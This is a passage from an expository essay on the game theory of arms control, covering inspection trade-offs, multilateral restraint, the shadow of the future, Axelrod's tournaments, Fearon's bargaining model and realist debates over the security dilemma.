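Whether management is enough without penalties depends on why a state breaks the rules. Japan understood the limit on cruisers but wanted bigger ships, so a clearer text would not have stopped it from exceeding the limit. But when breaches come from confusion or incapacity, a harsher penalty burdens honest parties and deters hardly anyone. Consultation can also prevent false alarms by letting the accused state explain itself before the other side retaliates.

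A shipping example that Downs and colleagues take from a study by Ronald Mitchell shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited the amount of oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were many times the legal limit. The rules adopted in 1978 instead required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Port officials could check for the tanks and detain a ship without the right certificate, and detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The new rules made violations both easier to see and more expensive, so the case fits both explanations.

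### When inspection exposes a state to attack

Even if better detection can replace heavy penalties, rivals may not be able to agree on inspections thorough enough to catch any breach. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they often cannot, because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also learn other things. A visit to a missile base, for example, may show them how to attack it.

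In their model, A watches B, which can secretly try to arm. An agreement saves both states the costs of arming and of any conflict that would follow. Out of these savings, A rewards B for its restraint. A stops the reward if it catches B trying to arm or if B succeeds. Leaving out the discounting of later payoffs, an agreement that B will keep is possible if

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that one period of secret effort produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that A detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the total saving from the agreement, which is the most A can offer B as a reward and then take away. G is how much better off B would be with the weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is B's expected loss from cheating, and the right side is its expected gain.

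If S is 10, G is 40, k is 1 and λ is 10 per cent, B's expected gain from an attempt is 0.1 × 40 − 1 = 3, and the condition holds if τ is at least about 22 per cent. If B can work faster, so that λ is 20 per cent, its expected gain rises to 7 and τ must be at least about 63 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum value of τ the transparency requirement.

There is also a maximum level of inspection, called the security requirement. As B opens more sites, A learns more that would help it in a war or an arms race. At some point A would do better by using that knowledge than by keeping the agreement. Suppose that point comes when B is open enough for A to detect half of all attempts. Any level of inspection that gives A between a 22 and a 50 per cent chance of detection will then work for the slower B. No level will work for the faster B, because inspections good enough to satisfy A are too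 dangerous for B.

In the model, the two states could always reach an agreement if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, however tempting the weapon and however slow A's response. With perfect inspection, A would learn of B's arming at once and respond exactly as it would have without an agreement. A would be no worse off for having signed, and both states would have saved money in the meantime. This result conflicts with the usual view that fear of cheating prevents arms control. It assumes that A would respond as fast under an agreement as without one, but a government that has cut its forces or closed its production lines may not be able to.

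The width of the workable range depends on the weapon and on what else is nearby. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the uranium or plutonium for bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Turning the material into weapons is a small activity that many military bases could hide, so inspectors would have to visit those bases and would see much else there. Civilian uses also make a breach harder to recognise. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this difficulty, which also arises with AI.

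Their most detailed case is Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It was also trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Saddam's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors needed to see them, but a visit could also show plotters how he was protected. The security organisation that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected Saddam. Iraq obstructed few visits to other kinds of site. On captured recordings, Saddam and senior officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

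The war was an enormous penalty for a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman believe that without the conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the war would not have happened. The recordings and the pattern of obstruction support the claim about inspection. The claim about the war is less certain, because Iraq may also have doubted that the United States would lift sanctions even if inspectors found nothing. If a state expects the same punishment whether it complies or cheats, p equals f in the earlier formula, and no penalty, however large, gives it a reason to comply.

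The years between the world wars are closer to the case of equal rivals. The great powers limited battleships, which spies and newspapers could count. They did not limit armies or air forces, because France insisted on inspection for those and Britain refused it. The British Admiralty warned that inspectors might find stocks of war material at a "dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. Coe and Vaynman say that spying was good enough to check the naval limits, but Downs and colleagues report that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Both can be right, because spies who would almost certainly notice an extra battleship could easily miss a few thousand extra tons on a cruiser.

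During the Cold War, the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but signed the similar SALT I agreement in 1972, after satellites let each side count the other's missile launchers without entering its territory. They accepted inspectors in 1987, once they had found procedures that revealed less.

Coe and Vaynman describe arms control as exceedingly rare but do not count agreements. They calculate that the arms competitions in their three cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The trade-off therefore arose in some of the most expensive competitions in history, but the figure does not show how much of that spending it caused. Coe and Vaynman also note that agreements became more common in the later twentieth century, and they tentatively attribute this to better surveillance.

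### More than two parties

Oye argues that adding parties makes cooperation harder for three reasons. The states need more time and information to find terms that suit them all. A larger group is more likely to include a state that cares little about the future or cannot tell compliance from cheating. And it becomes difficult to punish a cheater without hurting everyone else.

A game in Zagare (2021), in *Multilateral Arms Races*, can be used to quantify the last of these. Each of three states either arms or holds back. A state that holds back loses 1 unit but creates 2 units of benefit, which all three share equally.

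| States that arm | Payoff to each state that arms | Payoff to each state that holds back |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 |
| One | 4/3 | 1/3 |
| Two | 2/3 | −1/3 |
| All three | 0 | – |

Whatever the others do, each state does better by arming, as in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose all three hold back until A starts to arm. A then gets 4/3, while B and C get 1/3 each. If B arms in response, A's payoff falls by 2/3, but C's falls by the same amount even though C has not armed. C now has a reason to arm as well, and if it does, all three get zero.

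B and C could instead both keep holding back and get 1/3 each, which is better than a general arms race. In Zagare's analysis, which draws on work by the political scientist Norman Schofield, a group of m states out of n can gain by holding back if m is greater than n/r. Here r is the benefit that one state's restraint creates divided by what that state gives up by it. With three states and r at 2, n/r is 1.5, so two states are enough. If r were below 1.5, no pair could gain by holding back while the third armed. Even when a pair can gain, each member would get 2/3 instead of 1/3 by leaving it, so something else, such as a common threat, has to keep the two together.

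If the pair holds together, it can offer the third state enough to make joining worthwhile. When all three hold back from arming, they have 3 units to divide. B and C could offer A 5/3, which is more than the 4/3 it gets by arming, and still have 2/3 each. Zagare sees a similar process at the Washington naval conference. The United States and Britain first agreed on a plan between themselves. Japan wanted a better ratio, but accepted the one they proposed after they let it keep a new battleship, the Mutsu, and promised not to fortify some of their Pacific bases. At Geneva in 1927, the Americans and British could not agree with each other about smaller warships, and the conference failed.

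States can also make punishment more selective. Oye's example is the committee through which Japan and the NATO countries restricted sales of militarily useful technology to the Soviet Union. Its list defined which exports counted as a breach, so members had no cause to retaliate over anything else. States can instead leave some countries out of an agreement, but this usually reduces the gains, and for some purposes it does not work at all, since one supplier outside an embargo can be enough to defeat it.

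A state outside a two-party agreement can weaken it. In August 2019 the United States left the 1987 treaty on ground-launched missiles. American officials cited Russian violations, but Zagare argues that their main concern was China, which was building up missiles that the treaty did not restrict. If so, even full Russian compliance might not have kept the United States in the treaty.

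## Expected future dealings and the shadow of the future

A state that cheats on an arms agreement usually gains at once and loses later. Whether the later losses outweigh the early gain depends on how much the state cares about the future and how likely it thinks its dealings with the other state are to continue. The discount factor, δ, combines the two. If state B values a unit of benefit next year at 95 per cent of a unit today, and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the two states will still be dealing with each other on the same terms, its δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86.

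### How much the future has to count

Suppose A follows a trigger strategy, keeping the deal until B breaks it and then arming in every later period. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematician John Nash described this strategy in his comments on a draft of Flood's report on the 1950 experiment. Nash noted that it can be an equilibrium in a game with no fixed end, meaning that neither player gains by changing course alone.

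If B keeps the deal too, it gets 3 now, 3δ for the next period, 3δ² for the one after, and so on. If it cheats now, it gets 5 and then 1 in each later period, discounted in the same way.

- Keeping the deal: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- Cheating now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)
- Keeping the deal pays if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)
- Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ
- So δ must be at least 2/4, or 0.5

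At δ = 0.6, keeping the deal is worth 7.5 to B and cheating is worth 6.5. At δ = 0.4, keeping it is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7. B can't do better by planning to cheat later, because it would face the same comparison then.

In general, a state does at least as well by keeping the deal as by cheating when δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P). If R were 4 instead of 3, a δ of 0.25 would be enough. If T were 9 instead of 5, δ would have to be at least 0.75. The payoff S does not appear in the formula because only the cheated state receives it.

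The punishment doesn't have to last for ever. If A arms for three periods before going back to the deal, B is deterred when its δ is at least about 0.54. If A arms for only two periods, B's δ must be at least about 0.62. One period of punishment doesn't deter B at any δ below 1.

Slow detection makes a much bigger difference. If B's cheating goes unseen for k periods, B receives 5 units in each of those periods before the arms race resumes. Keeping the deal is then worthwhile for B only if δ^k (δ to the power k) is at least 0.5. This means that the periods after A's response begins must carry at least half of the total weight B gives to the present and future.

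| Periods before the rival responds (k) | Lowest δ that sustains the deal | Lowest δ if each state subtracts half its rival's payoff from its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The last column allows for relative gains. If a state places a weight of w on its rival's payoff, the threshold for k = 1 is (2 + 3w)/(4 + w), which reaches 1 when w = 1.

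A may not know how long it will take to discover cheating. If A has the same chance q of discovering it in every period, δ must be at least 1/(1 + q). With q at 25 per cent, discovery takes four periods on average and δ must be at least 0.8.

Quick detection can therefore make up for impatience. A government with a yearly discount factor of 0.4 would cheat if discovery took a year. If discovery took three months, its discount factor over that period would be about 0.8, and it would keep the deal.

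### When the end is in sight

Suppose both states know that they will face this choice exactly ten times. In the tenth round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both arm. In the ninth, both know that they will arm in the tenth whatever happens, so they arm then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they arm from the start. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

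The argument also holds without a fixed last round. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case where both players can foresee that the chance of another round will eventually fall too low, and stay too low, to deter cheating. They will defect at that point and, by the same reasoning, before it.

But the argument depends on each side being certain that the other will reason this way, and certain that the other is equally sure about them. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that if a player thinks its opponent might simply return like for like, both may cooperate until close to the end. In experiments, people play long games with a known end much as they play games without one, except in the last few rounds.

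Oye doubts that a known last round matters much between states, because governments do not generally know when their last dealings will be. He does expect a leader in a final term to care less about the future than one who hopes for re-election. Cooperation can also continue past a treaty's expiry date. The SALT I limits on missile launchers were due to lapse in 1977, after five years, but the United States and the Soviet Union both announced that they would keep observing them while they negotiated a successor.

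### Why patience does not guarantee restraint

A high enough δ makes restraint possible but not certain. If each side expects the other to arm in every period whatever it does, its best reply is to arm in every period too, however patient it is, so constant arming is also an equilibrium. More generally, according to what game theorists call the folk theorem, if players care enough about the future, there are equilibria in which they cooperate in all rounds, in none, or in any fraction in between.

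Two pairs of rivals with the same payoffs and patience could behave quite differently if they expect different things of each other. One pair might race for decades while the other keeps a treaty. A treaty may help simply by setting a date when both sides expect restraint to start. The folk theorem also makes the theory hard to test, because among patient rivals almost any record of arming and restraint is consistent with some equilibrium.

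### Axelrod's tournaments

Since theory allows so many outcomes, Robert Axelrod ran a computer tournament to find out which strategies do well. Most of the entrants were experts in game theory (Axelrod 1980, *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*). According to *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman 2015), fourteen people submitted programs, and Axelrod added one that chose at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. If both programs cooperated in every round of a match, each would earn 600 points. If both always defected, each would earn 200.

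Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, won with an average of 504 points. (The 2015 paper is by Amnon Rapoport.) It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. The top eight programs were all "nice", meaning they did not defect first, at least until the closing rounds. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. The entrants knew that a match would last 200 rounds, so backward induction should have led them to defect throughout, but most of them didn't.

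Tit-for-tat punishes more mildly than a trigger strategy. An opponent can cheat once, be cheated once in return, and then go back to cooperation. The opponent gets 5 and 0 in those two rounds instead of 3 and 3, so δ has to be at least 2/3 to deter this cheating.

Axelrod then told people the results and invited entries for a second tournament, in which 63 programs took part and tit-for-tat won again. To keep players from knowing which round would be the last, he drew match lengths from a distribution in which each round had a 0.346 per cent chance of being the last. This is equivalent to a discount factor of about 0.997, which is higher than any threshold in the table above. The tournament is therefore evidence about which strategies do well when the future matters a great deal, but it provides little evidence about how much the future has to matter.

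In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code to run again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the repetitions, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent. Borufsen's entry behaves much like tit-for-tat, but it can break out of a cycle of retaliation, and it gives up on opponents that seem to be playing at random or defecting most of the time.

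Tit-for-tat's wins also depended on the tournament rules and on which programs entered. Rapoport and colleagues took the scores from the first tournament and tried every way of dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit-for-tat won only 11 per cent of these contests, while the runner-up in Axelrod's ranking won 30 per cent. They also ranked the programs by how many opponents each had outscored, and tit-for-tat came last because it can never outscore anyone. This might trouble a state that worries about relative gains, though not one that cares only about its own payoff. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* reports a test with 176 strategies and 50,000 repetitions in which tit-for-tat never finished first.

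### Mistakes and misreadings

Unlike Axelrod's programs, governments can misread what a rival has done, and they can cooperate or defect by accident. Suppose A and B both play tit-for-tat, and A breaks the deal once by mistake. In the next round B retaliates, while A copies B's earlier restraint and goes back to cooperating. In the round after that, A retaliates and B cooperates. They keep alternating until another mistake occurs, and each averages 2.5 units a round instead of 3. Another mistake may restore cooperation or leave them both defecting. Over a long enough game, even very rare mistakes bring the average down to 2.25. With trigger strategies, the first mistake ends cooperation for good.

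When Knight and colleagues gave every move in the second tournament a 1 per cent chance of being reversed, the share of cooperative moves fell from 75 to 65 per cent. Several middling entries rose to the top, and Borufsen's program, in tenth place, finished ahead of tit-for-tat. Knight and colleagues say this is a little unfair to the original entrants, many of whom would have written their programs differently if they had expected mistakes.

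The usual remedy is a more generous version of tit-for-tat, which sometimes cooperates even after its opponent has defected and so stops the cycle of retaliation. But with the standard payoffs, if a state overlooks more than a third of breaches, even a rival that cares about the future as much as the present gains from an occasional breach.

*Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports the results of thousands of tournaments with entrants drawn from 195 strategies. No strategy did well in all of them. Quick retaliation helped in short matches, and generosity helped when there were mistakes. The best strategies also tended to cooperate about as often as the other entrants did. That finding is hard to turn into advice for a government with only one main rival.

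Misreading can be worse between governments than between programs. Oye notes that the United States and the Soviet Union had markedly different ideas of what would violate the Basic Principles Agreement, their joint statement on conducting relations during détente. Each could then see its own retaliation as justified and its rival's as a new offence. So for two armed rivals, the tournaments support making restraint conditional while allowing for mistakes, rather than copying the rival's every move.

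### Ways to lengthen the shadow

States can make future payoffs matter more by dividing an agreement into small steps, an idea that Oye credits to Schelling and Axelrod. Suppose two states agree to scrap 1,000 missiles each. If they are to scrap them all at once, a state that cheats by keeping its missiles gets the whole advantage before the other can react. If they scrap 100 a year for ten years, with a tenth of the payoffs at stake each year, B gains 0.2 units by cheating in the first year. It then loses 0.2 units in each of the next nine years, for a discounted total of about 1.1 units when δ is 0.9.

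The tenth step is the weak point because nothing follows it. *Evolutionary games on graphs* therefore recommends combining small steps with an uncertain ending. Governments can do something similar by promising further negotiations before the last cuts take place.

Regular reviews and standing commissions give both sides a reason to expect another meeting and a place to clear up false alarms. The ABM Treaty had no end date, provided for a review every five years and set up a Standing Consultative Commission where the two governments could raise questions about compliance. But a schedule of meetings changes the payoffs only slightly, because a government that has decided to leave the treaty can also stop attending.

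Linking issues can lower the threshold. Suppose a breach of the arms agreement would also end a trade arrangement worth 1 unit a period to B. B would then lose 3 units a period instead of 2, and the threshold for δ would fall from 0.5 to 0.4. This works only if B has little to gain by cheating on trade. If the trade deal has the same payoffs as the arms deal, B can cheat on both at once, which doubles both its gain and its loss and leaves the threshold at 0.5. With linkage, a misunderstanding about missiles can also interrupt trade.

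### Why a long future can delay agreement

These devices all rely on a longer shadow of the future to favour cooperation, but Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argued that it can also make agreement harder to reach. States must first choose among what are usually many possible agreements, some better for one side and some for the other. The longer the terms will last, the more reason each side has to bargain hard over them.

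Fearon's model has two phases. In the first, two states bargain over which of two deals to adopt. Each prefers either deal to none, but they disagree about which is better. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in, and the lack of an agreement hurts both until one does. In the second phase, they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under the deal they have chosen. Both use trigger strategies, and neither can detect cheating until after a delay.

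The standard payoffs can show how the phases interact. Suppose one deal gives A 4 units a period and B 2, and the other gives A 2 and B 4. The state that gets 2 has more to gain by cheating, so either deal will hold only if δ is at least (5 − 2)/(5 − 1), or 0.75. Below that, the states have no reason to bargain seriously because neither deal would last. At higher values of δ, the state that gets its preferred deal will be 2 units a period better off for as long as the agreement continues, which is worth 10 units in total at δ = 0.8, 20 at δ = 0.9 and 200 at δ = 0.99. A state that holds out loses only 1 unit a period, because it gets 1 from the arms race instead of 2 from the worse deal.

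In the equilibria with delay, each state's chance of conceding at any moment leaves its rival indifferent between waiting and conceding. A larger prize makes waiting worthwhile even with a smaller chance of winning, so concessions become rarer. With these payoffs, the standoff lasts on average a little over 4 periods at δ = 0.8, a little over 9 at δ = 0.9 and about 100 at δ = 0.99.

In a milder example from Fearon, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one and leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year. Even in the slowest equilibrium, the two states agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time. In other equilibria, one of them may concede at once. Fearon therefore predicts damaging standoffs in only some cases where the shadow of the future is long.

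He also considers states that do not know how much their rival loses without an agreement. A state that loses little can hold out, so waiting becomes a way to prove that its losses are small. The expected delay again grows as the states become more patient.

If states bargain seriously only when they think an agreement would hold, historians who study serious negotiations will find plenty of haggling and little fear of cheating. Chayes and Chayes reported this pattern, and Downs and colleagues had already explained it in a similar way. Fear of cheating may have mattered most in cases where states never negotiated seriously.

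### Was the early Cold War a contest of endurance?

Fearon applies the argument to American and Soviet arms policy in the 1950s and 1960s. Both governments expected to deal with each other for a long time, so a short shadow of the future can't explain why they reached so few agreements. Part of the reason was the difficulty of monitoring. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and when the American diplomat Averell Harriman denied that inspectors would spy, Khrushchev replied that a mouse in a room with cheese will go for the cheese. The first serious result, the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, covered tests that each side could detect from outside and answer with tests of its own. Talks on banning all tests had been stuck for years over the number and conduct of inspections.

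SALT I fits the model well. Once satellites had made it possible to count launchers, the main obstacles were disagreements over terms. The two sides argued over the number and placement of missile defences, which missiles to count and what levels to allow.

Fearon makes a more ambitious claim about the 1950s. In a June 1955 memorandum, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon reads this as the reasoning of a government that considers an arms race costly but expects its rival to give in first.

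The political scientist Matthew Evangelista had studied the same negotiations and concluded that most American officials preferred the risks of an unrestrained race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with the Soviet Union. That would make the talks a Deadlock. Fearon accepts that this may be a reasonable description of the arms talks on their own, but thinks that Dulles and President Eisenhower saw them as part of a larger contest over the terms on which the Cold War would end. The word "cheaply" supports him, since it implies that Dulles would have settled on some terms. But the memorandum does not state those terms, and if the Soviet Union would never have accepted them, the situation is hard to distinguish from Deadlock.

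Fearon's two explanations are also in some tension. In his model, states hold out for better terms only when they expect the resulting deal to be enforceable. If American officials believed in the 1950s that they could not monitor an arms agreement, the model implies that they had no reason to hold out for a better one. Fearon could answer that they were waiting for a broader settlement or for a Soviet concession on inspection, but then the arms talks would be a weaker test of his theory.

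Fearon acknowledges that his assumption of only two possible deals also matters. In standard bargaining models, states that can propose any compromise and know how much each loses by waiting agree immediately, however patient they are. If they do not know each other's losses, then as those losses shrink, the delay disappears under some conditions (the Coase conjecture) and grows without limit under others. Fearon defends his assumption on the grounds that governments often find it hard to make new offers, because each one may require a fresh agreement among ministries and interest groups at home.

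Fearon's broader evidence is suggestive at best. Territorial disputes and civil wars, where a settlement would last a very long time, often drag on, while governments quickly agree on short-lived measures such as joint action in currency markets. But these cases differ in many other ways, and he admits he has only a rough measure of how much leaders discount the future.

If he is right, a shorter agreement may be easier to reach, because a side loses less by accepting worse terms for five years than for good. But a shorter agreement also gives each side less to lose by cheating, unless both expect to renew it. Deadlines can also help the sides reach agreement. In the trade talks known as the Kennedy Round, the decisive concessions came in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' legal authority ran out.

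### When one breach can end the game

The calculations in this section assume that after a breach the two states face the same choice again with the same payoffs. Oye considers this a demanding condition. Yearly military budget decisions come close to meeting it, because a rival can still respond to a modest increase the following year. When weapons favour the attacker, a surprise attack does not meet it, because the attack changes what the victim can do afterwards.

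Suppose that cheating gives B a chance v of gaining an advantage that A can never answer, and that B then receives 5 units in every later period. Otherwise, the arms race resumes as before. B does at least as well by keeping the deal only if δ × (1 − v) is at least 0.5. With v at 25 per cent, δ must be at least 0.67, and with v at 40 per cent, at least 0.83. Once v reaches 50 per cent, no δ below 1 is enough. Above that level, cheating becomes more attractive the more B cares about the future, because a patient state puts a higher value on lasting dominance.

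Fearon makes the same point about tit-for-tat, which can fail when the outcome of one round shifts power so much that later retaliation is ineffective. In a civil war, for example, a faction that gains control of the state can break its promises once and destroy its opponents. Between states, an advantage has this effect only if its owner can use it to win without unacceptable losses, the same condition Powell attached to relative gains. When both rivals have nuclear forces that would survive an attack, v stays close to zero, and a state that discovers a breach one year can still respond the next.

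## When neorealists call restraint prudent

A government deciding whether to start keeping an arms agreement does not know whether its rival plans to comply for as long as the government does or to cheat from the first day. Prudence here means choosing well for one's own security despite that uncertainty. It requires no goodwill, and the prudent choice may be either arming or restraint.

Suppose state A thinks there is a chance q that state B plays a trigger strategy, and a chance 1 − q that B always cheats. A can start with restraint and arm only if B cheats, or it can arm from the beginning. With the standard payoffs and a discount factor of 0.8, A's totals over the whole future are these:

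| | B plays a trigger strategy | B always cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts with restraint** | 15 | 4 |
| **A arms from the start** | 9 | 5 |

Starting with restraint gains A 6 units if B reciprocates and costs it 1 unit if B cheats. It pays if 6q is at least 1 − q, so q must be at least 1/7, or about 14 per cent. In general, starting with restraint pays when

q × [(R − δP)/(1 − δ) − T] ≥ (1 − q) × (P − S).

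The term in square brackets is what A gains by cooperating with a rival that reciprocates. P − S is what A loses if the rival cheats, and A loses it only once because it arms in the next period.

If the weapon is so dangerous that S is −20 instead of 0, A loses 21 units instead of 1 when B cheats, and q must be at least 21/27, or about 78 per cent. B's temptation to cheat is the same as before, but A will no longer start cooperating if it thinks B is 70 per cent likely to reciprocate. Rivals may therefore fail to make an agreement that both would have kept, and a historian who looks only for broken treaties will miss such cases.

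| Discount factor (δ) | Lowest q if S = 0 | Lowest q if S = −5 | Lowest q if S = −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 86% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 14% | 50% | 78% |
| 0.9 | 6% | 27% | 57% |
| 0.95 | 3% | 14% | 37% |

A long future can offset much distrust, but slow detection weakens this effect. If A needed four periods to notice B's cheating, while B still noticed A's at once, the 14 per cent in the table would rise to 33 per cent and the 78 per cent to 91 per cent.

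### The possible and the probable

Neorealists disagree about which numbers belong in this formula, and some describe states that would not use it. Waltz wrote that looking out for dangers becomes a way of life for states, since any of them may resort to force at any time. John Mearsheimer of the University of Chicago describes international relations as a relentless competition for security. In *Dueling Realisms*, Brooks (1997) argues that both assume states respond to the mere possibility of attack, however unlikely. Other realists, whom Brooks calls postclassical, assume that states weigh the probability of an attack.

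A state that weighs probabilities considers both columns of the first table, but one that plans for the worst case considers only the right-hand column. In that column, starting with restraint yields 4 and arming yields 5, so the worst-case planner would arm even if q were 99 per cent.

Brooks finds three reasons for worst-case planning in neorealist writing: war can destroy a state; no government can be certain of another's intentions, which may also change; and a state's own defences are its only real assurance against attack. These reasons make caution understandable, but Brooks points out that neither they nor anarchy forces a rational state to ignore probabilities, especially when arms are expensive. He concludes that Waltz's theory relies mainly on the worst-case assumption for its explanations, and that neorealists have replaced an older view of people as aggressive with a view of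 them as fearful. He leaves open whether the assumption describes governments well.

The two kinds of state also treat the future differently. According to Brooks, a worst-case planner always puts present military readiness ahead of future economic strength, which amounts to a low δ. A state that weighs probabilities may accept some military risk if the economic gain is large enough. Brooks cites Britain in the mid-1930s and the Soviet Union in the late 1980s as states that took such a risk, and North Korea as one that did the opposite. Britain's experience shows that the military risk can be real.

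It can be hard to tell from a state's behaviour whether it uses the formula or plans for the worst case. If S were −1,000, a state using the formula with δ at 0.8 would need to be more than 99 per cent sure of its rival, so it would refuse almost every deal that a worst-case planner refuses. The two behave differently when being cheated would do little harm, because the worst-case planner still arms while the state using the formula may try restraint.

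### When arming brings no security

Both columns of the first table treat mutual arming as a safe fallback worth 1 unit a period. For some rivals it may be much worse, because of the problem Jervis (1978) describes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. When those states respond, the first state may end up in more danger than when it began. For example, Britain needed a strong navy to protect its imports, but a navy strong enough to do that could also threaten Germany's trade and colonies.

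Governments often overlook this effect of their own arms. A British army memorandum of 1903 compared what would happen if only Britain built a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, if only Russia did, and if both did. Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, which corresponds to R, the reward for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

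In *Realists as Optimists* (1994), Charles Glaser used the security dilemma to argue for arms control. He argued that self-help does not always favour competition. Arms control exposes a state to cheating, but an arms race exposes it to the chance of losing and to a rival made more dangerous by fear. A purely self-interested state must compare these risks. *Structural Realism in a more complex world* (Glaser 2003) lists both arming and restraint in building forces as ways a rational state can seek security.

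Lowering P in the formula represents this argument. With S at −20 and δ at 0.8, A had to be 78 per cent sure of B. If the danger of war makes mutual arming worth −2 instead of 1, the figure falls to 50 per cent. Compared with mutual arming, A now loses less if B cheats and gains more if the deal holds. So if the danger of war comes from the rival's fear, that fear is a reason to try restraint.

These arguments do not support restraint in every case. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) holds that if a state's situation calls for a build-up, arming is its best policy even though it might provoke a war. The best policy depends heavily on what the rival wants. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) explains that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, meaning one that wants more than security. Deterring an insecure state in the same way may make it more dangerous.

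Writers usually call Glaser's view defensive realism, because it holds that great powers can often best protect themselves by preserving the balance of power. Offensive realists, the best known of whom is Mearsheimer, hold that states have good reason to seek more power whenever they can get it at an acceptable risk. Brooks divides realists somewhat differently. Mearsheimer calls Waltz the leading defensive realist, but Brooks groups Waltz with Mearsheimer because both assume that states plan for the worst.

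In *Realists as Idealists*, a reply to Glaser, Mearsheimer (2011) grants for the sake of argument that great powers have often behaved recklessly, then asks what would happen to the first state to follow Glaser's advice. It would face states that may start wars they cannot win, as Imperial Germany, Imperial Japan and Nazi Germany did. Such states are harder to deter, because domestic politics may push them to attack when a careful government would not. Allies may arrive too late or be foolish themselves. The safest course for a sensible state could then be to become much stronger than everyone else, and even to consider preventive war against a rising rival.

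Mearsheimer admits that this would probably frighten the reckless states into behaving worse. He also gives no estimate of how common they are. Three disastrous examples show that q should not be 100 per cent, but a state facing a particular rival needs to know how likely that rival is to be reckless. If being cheated would do it little harm, the state could be 80 per cent sure that the rival would cheat and still do well to start with restraint.

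His other objection is harder to answer. Glaser's theory is about what states should do, and Glaser himself says they have often done something else. Even if restraint is prudent, its prudence explains an agreement only when the governments involved recognized it.

### Jervis's four worlds

Jervis argued that the strength of the security dilemma depends largely on the offence-defence balance and on whether weapons and policies for defence look different from those for attack. The offence-defence balance is whether it is easier to take territory and destroy the other side's army or to protect one's own.

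The balance between attack and defence determines whether an arms race settles down. Suppose a state can offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack by spending 50 cents on defence, but its new forces also alarm the rival. If A spends an extra $100 million, B replies with $50 million, A with $25 million, and so on, and the total never exceeds $200 million. If each dollar takes two dollars to offset, B replies with $200 million, A with $400 million, and spending grows without limit. In a crisis, when attack has the advantage, even a state that wants peace may strike first if it thinks war is coming.

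When defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones, a peaceful state can protect itself without alarming anyone. It also gets a warning when a rival starts to buy offensive weapons, and the two states can agree to ban them. Combining this variable with whether attack or defense has the advantage gives four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
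| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states have to arm as aggressors do, and crises reward striking first. | States still alarm each other, but all of them can be fairly secure. Jervis thinks most of history comes closest to this. |
| **Offensive and defensive forces look different** | Peaceful states can show what they are and get warning of aggression, but an attack may still succeed. | Doubly stable. Peaceful states have no reason to buy weapons of attack, and an aggressor's purchases give it away. |

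Each variable affects the prudence calculation. A strong defence raises S, because a state that has been cheated can still defend itself. Being able to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones helps a state estimate q. Jervis writes that the prospects for cooperation are best when a state would lose little if others cheated it but a great deal if cooperation broke down altogether. The prospects are worse when nobody can hurt the state, because its rivals have no leverage over it.

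The Washington naval agreements came close to this combination for the United States and Japan. Because Japan had a smaller navy and the American islands were unfortified, the ocean protected each country from the other. A Japanese diplomat later described the aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense." The arrangement lasted only while Japan was content with what it had.

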